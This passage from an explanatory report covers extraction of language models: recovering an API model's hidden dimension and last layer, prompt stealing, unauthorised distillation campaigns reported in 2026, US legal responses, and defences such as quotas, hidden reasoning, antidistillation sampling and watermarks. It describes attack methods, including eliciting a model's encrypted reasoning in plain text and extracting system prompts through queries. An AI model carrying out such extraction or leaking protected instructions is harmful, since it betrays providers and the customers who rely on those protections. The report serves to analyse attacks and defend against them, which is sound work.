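|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

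OpenAI confirmed all five dimensions but asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers recovered the whole last layer only for ada and babbage, where it matched the real weights almost exactly after a change of coordinates, and then deleted the data. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. For gpt-3.5-turbo they measured a drop between 4,600 and 4,650 and guessed that the true value was 4,096, since designers usually choose powers of two and faulty answers can only raise the estimate. The guess is plausible but has not been publicly confirmed.

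OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. According to *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026), the major models no longer accept the queries the attack depended on. Finlayson and colleagues were less worried about the leak. They argued that knowing the hidden dimension does not help a competitor build a better model, and that customers could use the leak to check which model a provider is running and whether the provider has changed it without notice.

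The stolen layer is a small part of a large model. If Larchfield's model had a hidden dimension of 16,384 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its last layer would contain about 1.6 billion weights, or 0.3 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, because the calculations before the last multiplication are nonlinear.

### Why the other layers remain out of reach

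Carlini and colleagues list several reasons why the attacks on ReLU networks do not work on language models. Finding a kink requires moving the input by tiny amounts, but a language model takes tokens as input, and a token can only be replaced by another token. The models also contain components that the attacks cannot handle, such as attention, which lets the model combine information from different parts of a text. They are many times larger than any network that researchers have extracted, and their APIs return numbers with limited precision, if they return any.

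Another obstacle was that most language models use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so there are no kinks to find. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) partly removes this obstacle by using the curvature of the output instead. The attack targets the feed-forward block, which occurs in every layer and contains a large share of a model's weights. On small image models, it recovered the directions of a block's input weights to a good approximation. A surrogate block built on these directions gave the full model more than 92 per cent agreement with the original.

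Measuring curvature at one point takes 2*d*² + 1 queries for a block with *d* inputs. That was 8,193 queries in the experiments, where blocks had 64 inputs, and would be about 34 million for a block with 4,096 inputs.

Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, studied the more complicated blocks in current language models, which multiply the results of two separate calculations. They reproduced the outputs of blocks or parts of blocks taken from the open models Qwen, Llama and Gemma with a median error below one per cent, provided the blocks ran in high-precision arithmetic. In four tests with less precise arithmetic, the median error was between 0.3 and 4.6 per cent, and no copy matched all the stored weights.

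Both attacks assume that the attacker can feed numbers directly into a block and read what comes out. An API customer can do neither, because the prompt passes through all the earlier layers before reaching the block, and the block's output passes through all the later ones. Hasan and Vassilev suggest that an attacker might get direct access where a provider runs parts of a model as separate services. Shi and Fu call working out a block's responses from the model's final output an "unsolved" problem.

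Other papers address the remaining assumptions. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover attention weights in theory, but its setting is simplified and, according to the paper, has no immediate implications. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) considers attackers who do not know the architecture in advance.

The number of queries may be less of a barrier than it seems. The 2020 attack on the digit recogniser used about 30 queries per parameter. At that rate, Larchfield's 500 billion weights would take 15 trillion queries. If each query produced a single token, the company's entire capacity could answer them in just under six months. No attacker could get that much capacity unnoticed, but the larger barrier is the lack of a method for turning the answers into weights. Without one, more queries do not help,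 and full recovery of a frontier model's weights through an ordinary API is not in sight.

Individual design choices are easier to discover. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) infers how a model that handles images cuts them into pieces, and uses this to make images that mislead that family of models. This counts as extracting a small part of the architecture. Identifying a model is different because it reconstructs nothing. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a tool called LLMmap that recognises which of 42 known model versions is behind an application, with over 95 per cent accuracy after eight exchanges. An attacker can then choose methods that work against that version.

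### Other secrets that answers can reveal

A model's answers can also leak information about things other than the model. Attackers get this information through queries, as they do in extraction, so the two attacks differ only in their goal.

| Attack | What the attacker has at the end | Who mainly loses by it |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | A working surrogate, or some weights or design details | The provider |
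| Training-data extraction | Passages or images that the model memorised | The people and companies the data came from |
| Membership inference | A yes or no on whether a certain record was in the training data | The person the record describes |
| Prompt stealing | The hidden instructions that an application gives the model | The company that built the application |

The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes much the same distinction, separating attacks that recover training samples or reveal whether a sample was in the training data from attacks that replicate the model. The practical difference is that a replica can answer new questions. Someone who gets Larchfield's model to reproduce a page of its training data has that page but still needs Larchfield's model to answer anything else.

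Membership inference reveals even less text but can still do serious harm. If a hospital trained a model only on records of patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that person's diagnosis.

Prompt stealing takes the text that an application sends to the model along with each customer's message. It is often confused with model extraction because companies regard their prompts as part of their product, but a thief can use the stolen prompt with any other model. *From Models to Services* reports that simple text queries reliably extract such prompts, including from commercial systems, and that telling the model to keep the prompt secret is a weak defence.

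Attackers can also extract a model to prepare a different attack. Earlier researchers had reconstructed a recognisable face from a face recognition model with about 20,600 queries, so reconstructing all 40 faces in a model of 40 people would have taken some 800,000. Tramèr and colleagues first extracted such a model with 41,216 queries, then reconstructed the faces from their own copy, which they could query as often as they liked without the owner seeing. A provider that looked only for attempts to reconstruct faces would have missed the attack, since every query it received served to copy the model.

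For some models, extracting the model also extracts some of its training data. In kernel logistic regression, a less common variant of the method described above, the model's parameters include some of its training examples. When Tramèr and colleagues extracted a model of this kind trained on handwritten digits, the parameters they recovered included recognisable images of individual training examples.

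## Unauthorised distillation of large language models

Companies use distillation to obtain a large language model's abilities without its weights. They train their own model, called the student, on the answers of the stronger model, called the teacher. Providers regularly distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, and distillation is unauthorised only when the teacher's owner forbids it. In 2026 several American providers, and later the US government, accused Chinese companies of unauthorised distillation involving many millions of requests.

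### From prompts to a trained student

A distiller starts by choosing prompts, because a student model improves mainly at the kinds of task it is trained on. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a typical example, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back up its findings with complete reasoning. Any customer might send such a prompt, and it becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts.

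The distiller then collects the answers and, if possible, the reasoning that led to them. If the answer to a mathematics problem is "17", a student model trained only on the answer has a token or two to imitate, whereas a worked solution may contain several hundred tokens, each an example of how to continue from the ones before it.

Next, the distiller removes refusals and answers that are wrong or badly formatted, for instance by testing the code the teacher wrote. If Larchfield's model solves 80 of 100 programming problems, the distiller keeps only those 80 solutions. The student then trains only on correct work, which favours accuracy over fidelity to the teacher.

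The student's weights change during fine-tuning, which is further training of a model that already handles language well. The software goes through the teacher's answer token by token and checks how much probability the student gave to each token the teacher wrote. The training then tries to reduce the loss:

L = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is token number t of the answer, and q is the student's probability for it. If the student gives the four tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30 + 0.11 = 3.32. Most of the loss comes from the third token, where the student was furthest from the teacher. Raising that probability to 0.6 cuts the loss to 1.53.

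One answer shows only which tokens the teacher happened to pick, but over many answers the student's average loss is lowest when its probabilities equal the teacher's. If the teacher chooses among three tokens with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, a thousand answers will contain them about 670, 240 and 90 times, and the student fits those counts best by assigning the same probabilities. An API that returns log-probabilities reveals these probabilities in a single query.

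The data set used for distillation can be small. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in November 2026, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them, which produced 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

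A teacher can also act as a grader. The student writes several attempts at a task, the teacher scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. A simple method reinforces only the attempts that score above average, so if four attempts score 3, 5, 5 and 9, with an average of 5.5, it reinforces only the last. This is a form of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Using a teacher as the grader helps where no automatic test exists, as with the quality of an essay. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria for this purpose. A student trained this way learns from the teacher's judgement and may never see an answer the teacher wrote.

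### What the student acquires

Distillation transfers selected skills rather than everything a leading model can do, and it still requires computing power for training, according to The Straits Times. The distiller also needs a capable model to start from. The distilled model falls behind as soon as the original improves. When Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

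Distillation may transfer skills that the prompts do not cover. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, distillation from a frontier model helped student models progress towards dangerous biological and cyber capabilities even when the training data contained little about those subjects. This is plausible because general reasoning helps with almost any task, but Anthropic does not give the size of the effect. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, describes an experiment on the same question for cyber skills.

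The student is much less likely to acquire the teacher's safeguards. Some of these, such as account checks and separate programs that screen requests, run only on the provider's servers. The teacher's tendency to refuse dangerous requests would transfer only if the training data contained refusals, and a distiller who filters for useful answers removes them. The student's developer can add new safeguards.

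### Whether this is reverse engineering

Reverse engineering usually means examining a finished product to find out how it works. Carlini and colleagues did this when they recovered the width and last layer of OpenAI's models from log-probabilities. A distiller trains a student model to imitate the teacher's answers without learning how the teacher produces them. The student may have a tenth as many weights as the teacher and a different architecture.

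Distillation copies the teacher's behaviour, even when the student is trained on captured reasoning. That reasoning shows the steps the teacher wrote on the way to an answer, which is more than the answer alone shows, and a student can learn to follow them. But the steps are also output, and do not show which calculations in the network produced them. Capturing protected reasoning therefore copies behaviour the provider meant to keep private.

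The distillers reverse-engineered some of the defences. According to Anthropic, one company sent Claude over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract the hidden reasoning. Most failed, and the company built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

Distillation counts as model extraction under the definition used here, which only requires reconstructing a model's behaviour. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, treats the two terms as synonyms. This slightly overstates the overlap, because many of the accused companies used several American models to train the same student model, so the student is not a copy of any one of them.

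### The campaigns reported in 2026

On 12 February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) listed distillation first among the threats it covered. In the largest case made public at the time, one campaign sent more than 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Computer Weekly reports that OpenAI told Congress the same month that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models.

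In its first disclosure, on 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these and concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. DeepSeek was responsible for only about 150,000. In some, it asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an existing answer. In others, it asked for harmless-sounding replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid topics that China censors.

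The company's report of 10 September covers seven Chinese companies. The daily averages below are counts divided by the number of days. For Alibaba and Moonshot, the divisor is 92, on the assumption that the count covers every day from May to July.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
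| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | | |
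| SenseTime | None | No figure | | |

The totals add up to about 190 million, but they are a poor measure of how much training data each company obtained. DeepSeek's total is less than a tenth of Alibaba's, yet its daily rate was more than half of Alibaba's. Anthropic also counts different activities as exchanges. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and trained its Qwen models on the results. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already captured. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, so those exchanges served paying users as well as producing training data. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 such requests in ten days, while its customers believed they were using Kimi.

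Even Alibaba's campaign was small compared with the output of a large service. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, the campaign collected 151 billion tokens. Larchfield's chips could generate that many in under two days, or about 2 per cent of their capacity over three months.

#### Two figures for Alibaba

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports that Anthropic gave a much lower figure for Alibaba in a June letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. The September report does not explain the difference between this and its own figure of 151 million.

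Growth alone can hardly explain the difference, so Anthropic probably traced further traffic to Alibaba later or changed its way of counting. If both counts were complete, at least 122 million exchanges took place after the June count ended. At the campaign's peak rate, which Anthropic puts at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, that many would take about 41 days. The June count would therefore have had to end by about 20 June, with the campaign running at its peak every day until the end of July. The account numbers are also hard to compare, because the September report mentions one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and a second whose size it does not give.

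#### The advisory of 8 September

The US government's most detailed accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. The agencies write that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Anthropic's report does not mention StepFun, but it includes Xiaomi and SenseTime, which are not among the agencies' six.

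According to the agencies, the companies reached the models directly through providers' APIs, through cloud companies, and through aggregators, which resell access to many models and remove information about the user. They also used "transfer stations", grey-market proxy services that hide a request's country of origin. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. If a provider blocked one route, the companies' software automatically switched to another. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) notes that some of these techniques have no equivalent in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue.

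Anthropic adds that the proxy services open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards or API keys. Some also save their customers' conversations and sell them. SenseTime bought such transcripts, and MiniMax ran its own proxy service through a shell company that concealed the connection.

The advisory's dates for DeepSeek are inconsistent. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September. R1 came out in January 2025, before any of the Claude models on the list. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so the list may be right if the agencies meant the updated versions, but then the period is wrong.

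The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI lets anyone download and run that model. They write that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic, which makes Fable, mentions only one distillation case involving it. That case appears to be Zhipu's, and Zhipu gave up on Fable because its safeguards spoiled the results. The agencies may know of data that reached Moonshot in some other way, such as purchased transcripts. These discrepancies don't disprove the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly which model was trained on which.

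#### OpenAI's disclosure of 30 September

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to obtain protected reasoning. The activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, over 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted the pattern. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, writes that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* presents the same figure as the result of a later investigation, so the higher number may not mean that the campaign grew.

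OpenAI, like Anthropic, sends customers the model's reasoning in encrypted form. Without breaking the encryption, the operators took this reasoning from one conversation into another and got the model there to write it out in plain text. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek did the same with Claude. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, independent researchers found a related weakness at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, and could no longer exploit it after telling the companies.

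OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but is unsure whether all the operators belonged to the same group. It has not published how many requests succeeded. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, more than a week before the campaign peaked, so most of the campaign cannot have helped to train the released version.

### The argument that it is an attack

Anthropic defines illicit distillation as an industrial-scale, covert campaign to replicate a model's capabilities without permission. OpenAI's term, "adversarial distillation", requires systematic and unauthorised use but not secrecy. If a company openly trained a rival model on GPT's answers against OpenAI's terms, only OpenAI's definition would apply. The argument for calling unauthorised distillation an attack has four premises: the distiller obtained access by deception, the terms forbid the training,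 the student model lacks safeguards, and the distillation harms the provider.

Deception is the best reason of the four. Anthropic does not sell Claude to customers in China, and the companies it accuses could use the model only by hiding who and where they were. The use of stolen payment cards makes this ordinary fraud, regardless of how the answers are used. But deception in gaining access does not show that training on the answers is wrong in itself. The reason is also weaker if a company bought its transcripts from a vendor, as SenseTime may have, because the vendor may have deceived Anthropic without the company doing so.

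The terms of service are a weaker reason to call unauthorised distillation an attack. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without permission. Breaking these terms is a breach of contract, which people do not normally call an attack. Someone who buys second-hand transcripts may never have accepted the terms.

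The loss of safeguards matters mostly to third parties. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes a Zhipu model that, according to an American developer, can build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Anyone can download the Zhipu model's weights, and the committee estimates that removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars. This danger is serious, but it would be the same if Zhipu had trained the model without any help from Claude or GPT, so it does not settle whether distillation itself is an attack.

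On harm to the provider, the advisory finds that distillation makes a frontier model faster and cheaper to develop. It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because that figure excludes the cost of the distilled data. One sponsor of a bill on distillation told Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. However, competitors routinely harm each other lawfully, so harm to the provider adds little to the argument against distillation unless the conduct is already wrong for another reason.

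The argument is therefore strongest where a distiller used false accounts to obtain reasoning that the provider had hidden, which is a breach of confidentiality in the security engineering sense. It is weakest for a customer who uses a real name, pays the full price and trains on ordinary answers. That customer has broken a promise about how to use what the provider sold.

### Denials, evidence and double standards

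The accused companies and the Chinese government reject the accusations. In July, Moonshot denied that Kimi K3 was a product of distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. When the White House published a memo in April about "industrial-scale campaigns", the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. China's commerce ministry answered the September advisory within a day. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry holds that the accusations have no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique.

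There is little public evidence. Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical grounds for blaming Moonshot, and OpenAI told him it was withholding further information for security reasons. Anthropic has disclosed more about its methods. It cites matching internet addresses, details in requests that fitted the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and a campaign whose timing matched MiniMax's product plans. But it has not published the data, so outsiders cannot check its conclusions. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter because it competes with these companies and supports restrictions on chip exports to China. It argues that distillation explains Chinese progress that others take as a sign that the restrictions are failing.

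Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that companies and universities openly describe using American models to make training data. In a paper from April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce material for training smaller Qwen models. This evidence strongly supports the American providers' claim that their models are being distilled. It does not confirm the false accounts or the captured reasoning, for which the public still depends on the providers and the US agencies.

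How much distillation contributed to the student models' performance is also disputed. The US agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development of AI models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side has published a measurement that would settle the question, such as a comparison of the same model trained with and without the distilled data.

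Anthropic writes that distillation itself is legitimate, and the Chinese government encourages it as a way to bring cheaper AI into manufacturing. The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers have asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of training data begins. At a meeting in July, Chinese officials told American officials that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitment.

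The providers' own record makes their complaint less sympathetic. Authors accused Anthropic of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries to train its models. According to Fortune (2026), the company settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The advisory lists xAI's Grok models among the affected models.

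This weakens the claim that training on other people's text without permission is theft, though it does not excuse anyone who uses a stolen payment card. A provider that makes this claim about its own output would also have to accept it for the books and articles it trained on.

### The legal position in the United States

Reuters states that distillation is not illegal, but American officials have told Chinese regulators that some of the activity "could" amount to intellectual-property theft. The method of access can be unlawful whether or not the answers are used to train a model. Using stolen cards and keys is a crime, and breaking the terms of service can lead to a claim for breach of contract. Such a claim is hard to pursue against a company in another country that signed up under thousands of false names.

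The difference between copying and reverse engineering could matter in court. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a trade secret but expressly permits reverse engineering. A provider would first have to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret, which is probably easier for encrypted reasoning than for answers it sells to millions of people.

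The government has so far relied mainly on issuing warnings and sharing information. In an April memo, the White House promised to help American companies coordinate their defences, but Lawfare doubted that this would worry the Chinese companies. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply with certain goods without a licence. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had not listed any company for distillation. Zhipu is on the list, but was added before the 2026 disclosures.

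Congress has proposals but no law yet. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act was still waiting for a vote in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. A bipartisan bill, reported on 22 October, would have NIST write guidance on defending against distillation. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on China jointly recommended imposing costs on illicit extraction. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

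## Defences against extraction and how well they hold

Congress has not yet passed a law on unauthorised distillation, so providers rely mostly on their own defences. Some control who may use a model or how much each customer may use it. Others change what the model returns, or give the provider evidence that a rival's model was trained on its outputs. All of them can affect honest customers too, because a distiller's request may be identical to an ordinary one.

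### Who may ask

A provider can refuse to serve certain countries, check the identities of new customers and close accounts that break its terms. According to Help Net Security, the American agencies' September advisory recommends stricter identity checks and closer monitoring of single subscriptions that carry as much traffic as a large company would.

Such checks make false accounts more expensive to replace. Suppose an account costs a distiller $20. If it survives for 10,000 requests, it adds a fifth of a cent to the cost of each, which hardly matters. If Larchfield closes it after 100 requests, it adds 20 cents. Detecting false accounts quickly therefore matters as much as the checks at sign-up. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in distillation campaigns.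 Enforcement on that scale also suggests that distillers still find new accounts easily.

Honest customers must submit documents and wait for approval, and those in excluded countries get no service. Providers also lose business. Anthropic acknowledges turning away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. A trillion tokens would be almost twelve days of Larchfield's full output.

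A strict provider would exclude some researchers. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* points out that distillation is standard practice in the industry and that using closed models for it has long been a grey area. The American research institute Ai2, for example, distilled its Olmo models from a mix of open and closed ones. To a provider, a university collecting training data for a small open model may look much like a competitor doing the same.

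### How much one customer may ask

A quota caps the requests or tokens that one account can use in a given period. If Larchfield allows 1,000 answers a day, a distiller who wants 10 million answers within 30 days needs 334 accounts. Lowering the quota to 100 raises the number of accounts needed to 3,334, but it restricts every honest customer whose program needs more than 100 answers a day. Quotas work only alongside identity checks, because otherwise one distiller can pose as 334 customers.

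Quotas don't stop an attacker who needs only a small number of answers. Researchers in Shanghai distilled OpenAI's o1 with about 5,000 selected answers, and one Larchfield account could collect that many in five days.

According to The Tribune, Anthropic limits the usage of persistent abusers and now also bills them for requests it blocks, so distillers pay even when an attempt fails.

### What the provider returns

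The simplest restriction is to withhold log-probabilities. This works well against attacks that calculate weights, such as the recovery of the last layer of OpenAI's models. It does little against distillation, because a student model can learn the teacher's probabilities from many ordinary answers. Honest customers also lose a convenient measure of the model's confidence in each word.

The agencies also suggest differential privacy, a family of methods that add controlled noise to limit how much an observer can learn about what produced an output. Help Net Security notes that stronger protection makes the model less accurate and that providers can combine it with rate limits. The combination helps because averaging repeated answers reduces the noise. If the number in each answer has independent random error, the average of 100 answers has only a tenth of that error, so noise protects very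 little without a limit on repeated questions.

#### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI and Anthropic already show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to supervise programs that act on their own. He concedes that the reasoning is not a completely reliable record, but says it is often the first sign that such a program has stopped following orders. Without it, a bad process may run longer before anyone stops it. Making models harder to supervise seems to be the most serious drawback of any defence in use, and even a summary can leave out the detail that would have revealed a problem.

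#### Making answers worse teachers

A provider can also try to write answers that help a reader but not a student model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) does this while the model chooses its words. The provider keeps a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student and estimates how much damage each possible next token would do to it in training. It then makes the harmful tokens slightly more likely:

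pᵢ ∝ exp(zᵢ/T + λdᵢ)

This is the usual softmax with one added term, where dᵢ is the estimated damage and λ is the strength of the defence. For example, if three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0 at a temperature of 1, and only the second is harmful, with a damage score of 1, then a strength of 0.5 raises the second token's probability from 0.24 to 0.35 and lowers that of the most likely token from 0.67 to 0.57. Setting the strength too high would ruin the answer for everyone.

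In a talk on *Antidistillation Sampling*, one of the researchers described a setting at which the teacher still solved about 80 per cent of the problems while the student's accuracy fell from 62 to about 45 per cent. The teacher's reasoning mostly looked normal, but fragments of computer code appeared in problems about schoolchildren and their money, which would puzzle a customer. The speaker expected that a distiller could write filters to get around the defence.

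### What a provider can prove afterwards

Watermarks and fingerprints are meant to show that a particular model learned from the provider's, which could support a lawsuit or sanctions, but they do not prevent copying.

A watermark is a statistical pattern in the answers that a student may inherit. In a method called Radioactivity, a secret key and the last few tokens pick out a quarter of the vocabulary before each new token, and the software adds 2 to the logits of that quarter. If those tokens would together have had a probability of 25 per cent, they now have 0.25e² / (0.25e² + 0.75), or about 71 per cent. A student trained on such text may pick up a faint version of the same preference. The provider, who knows the key, counts how many of the student's *n* tokens fall in the favoured quarters. If the count is *g*, then

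z = (g − 0.25n) / √(0.1875n)

gives the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds chance. Suppose the student picks favoured tokens 27 per cent of the time. After 1,000 tokens, z is 1.5, which an innocent model would reach about one time in 14. After 10,000 tokens it is 4.6, which an innocent model would reach about once in half a million. A faint watermark can therefore be enough if the provider can question the suspect model at length. The price for honest customers is that the model sometimes chooses a less suitable word.

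Fingerprinting doesn't require the provider to change its model's answers. The provider puts a set of questions to the suspect model and checks how often its answers match the original's. A high match rate doesn't prove copying, because two good models agree on many questions simply by being right, and they may have learned from the same public text.

According to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*, researchers in August gave several open models 90 questions, along with the first few words of a proprietary model's hidden reasoning. Moonshot's Kimi K3 often continued much as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol had, whereas a DeepSeek model and the American model Inkling did not resemble Claude. The researchers wrote that this "cannot causally establish distillation". The result makes it more likely that Kimi's training data contained text from those models, but not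 that Moonshot collected the text itself.

### Ten defences against six attacks

Researchers usually test a defence with their own choice of models, data and attack, so their results are hard to compare. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a common test. Each attack sends 1,000 questions to a large open model, receives only the text of the answers and trains a small model on them. The comparison of attacks used a Llama model with 70 billion weights as the large model and one with 8 billion as the small model. The tests of defences used Qwen models with 72 billion and 7 billion weights. Most attacks drew on a pool of 100,000 questions, four fifths from real conversations with chatbots.

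Accuracy in the table is the student's average score on six standard tests. Fidelity measures how close in meaning the student's answers to 3,000 open-ended prompts are to the teacher's. A score of about zero means they are no more similar than unrelated texts. Similarity in meaning is a looser measure than the share of identical answers.

| Attack | What the student learns from | Accuracy (%) | Fidelity |
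|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | The teacher's full answers | 61.1 | 0.337 |
| SODA | Pairs of answers, one by the teacher and one by the student | 61.1 | 0.338 |
| Model Leeching | Only the solution, cut out of each answer | 61.1 | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Full answers to questions that grow out of a few initial ones | 59.1 | 0.349 |
| LoRD | The teacher's answers compared with the student's attempts | 57.4 | 0.289 |
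| GAD | A second model that tries to tell student from teacher | 55.8 | 0.148 |

Model Leeching shows how far accuracy and fidelity can diverge. Its student model scores as well as any other, but its outputs are not much like the teacher's. The more elaborate methods, LoRD and GAD, did worse than plain imitation.

The number of questions hardly affected the score. SeqKD reached 60.7, 61.1 and 60.5 per cent with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 questions. This is more likely because the student learned very little than because quotas are useless. With 100 questions, SeqKD adjusted the student's weights only three or four times, so nearly all of the 60.7 per cent probably came from ability the student already had, though Liu and colleagues do not report its score before training. Defences can only reduce what a student learns from the teacher, so the small effects they found are weak evidence against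 the defences.

#### Defences that alter the answers

Three of the ten defences try to make answers less useful for training a student model: antidistillation sampling, DOGe and Trace Rewriting. DOGe retrains the teacher's last layer, and Trace Rewriting rewrites each complete answer before the customer sees it. The table gives the student's accuracy in per cent.

| Defence | SeqKD | QEDKS | SODA |
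|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 63.3 | 57.7 |
| Antidistillation sampling | 56.8 | 59.8 | 58.3 |
| DOGe | 56.6 | 63.8 | 57.5 |
| Trace Rewriting | 57.3 | 62.6 | 57.1 |

The largest drop is 3.5 points, and in two of the nine cases the student did slightly better on the protected answers. Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to how each attack uses the answers. Training intensity may also explain some of them. QEDKS updated the student about four times as often as SeqKD and at ten times the learning rate, so its student probably learned more from the teacher, and protecting the answers could therefore lower its score more.

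#### Detectors, watermarks and fingerprints

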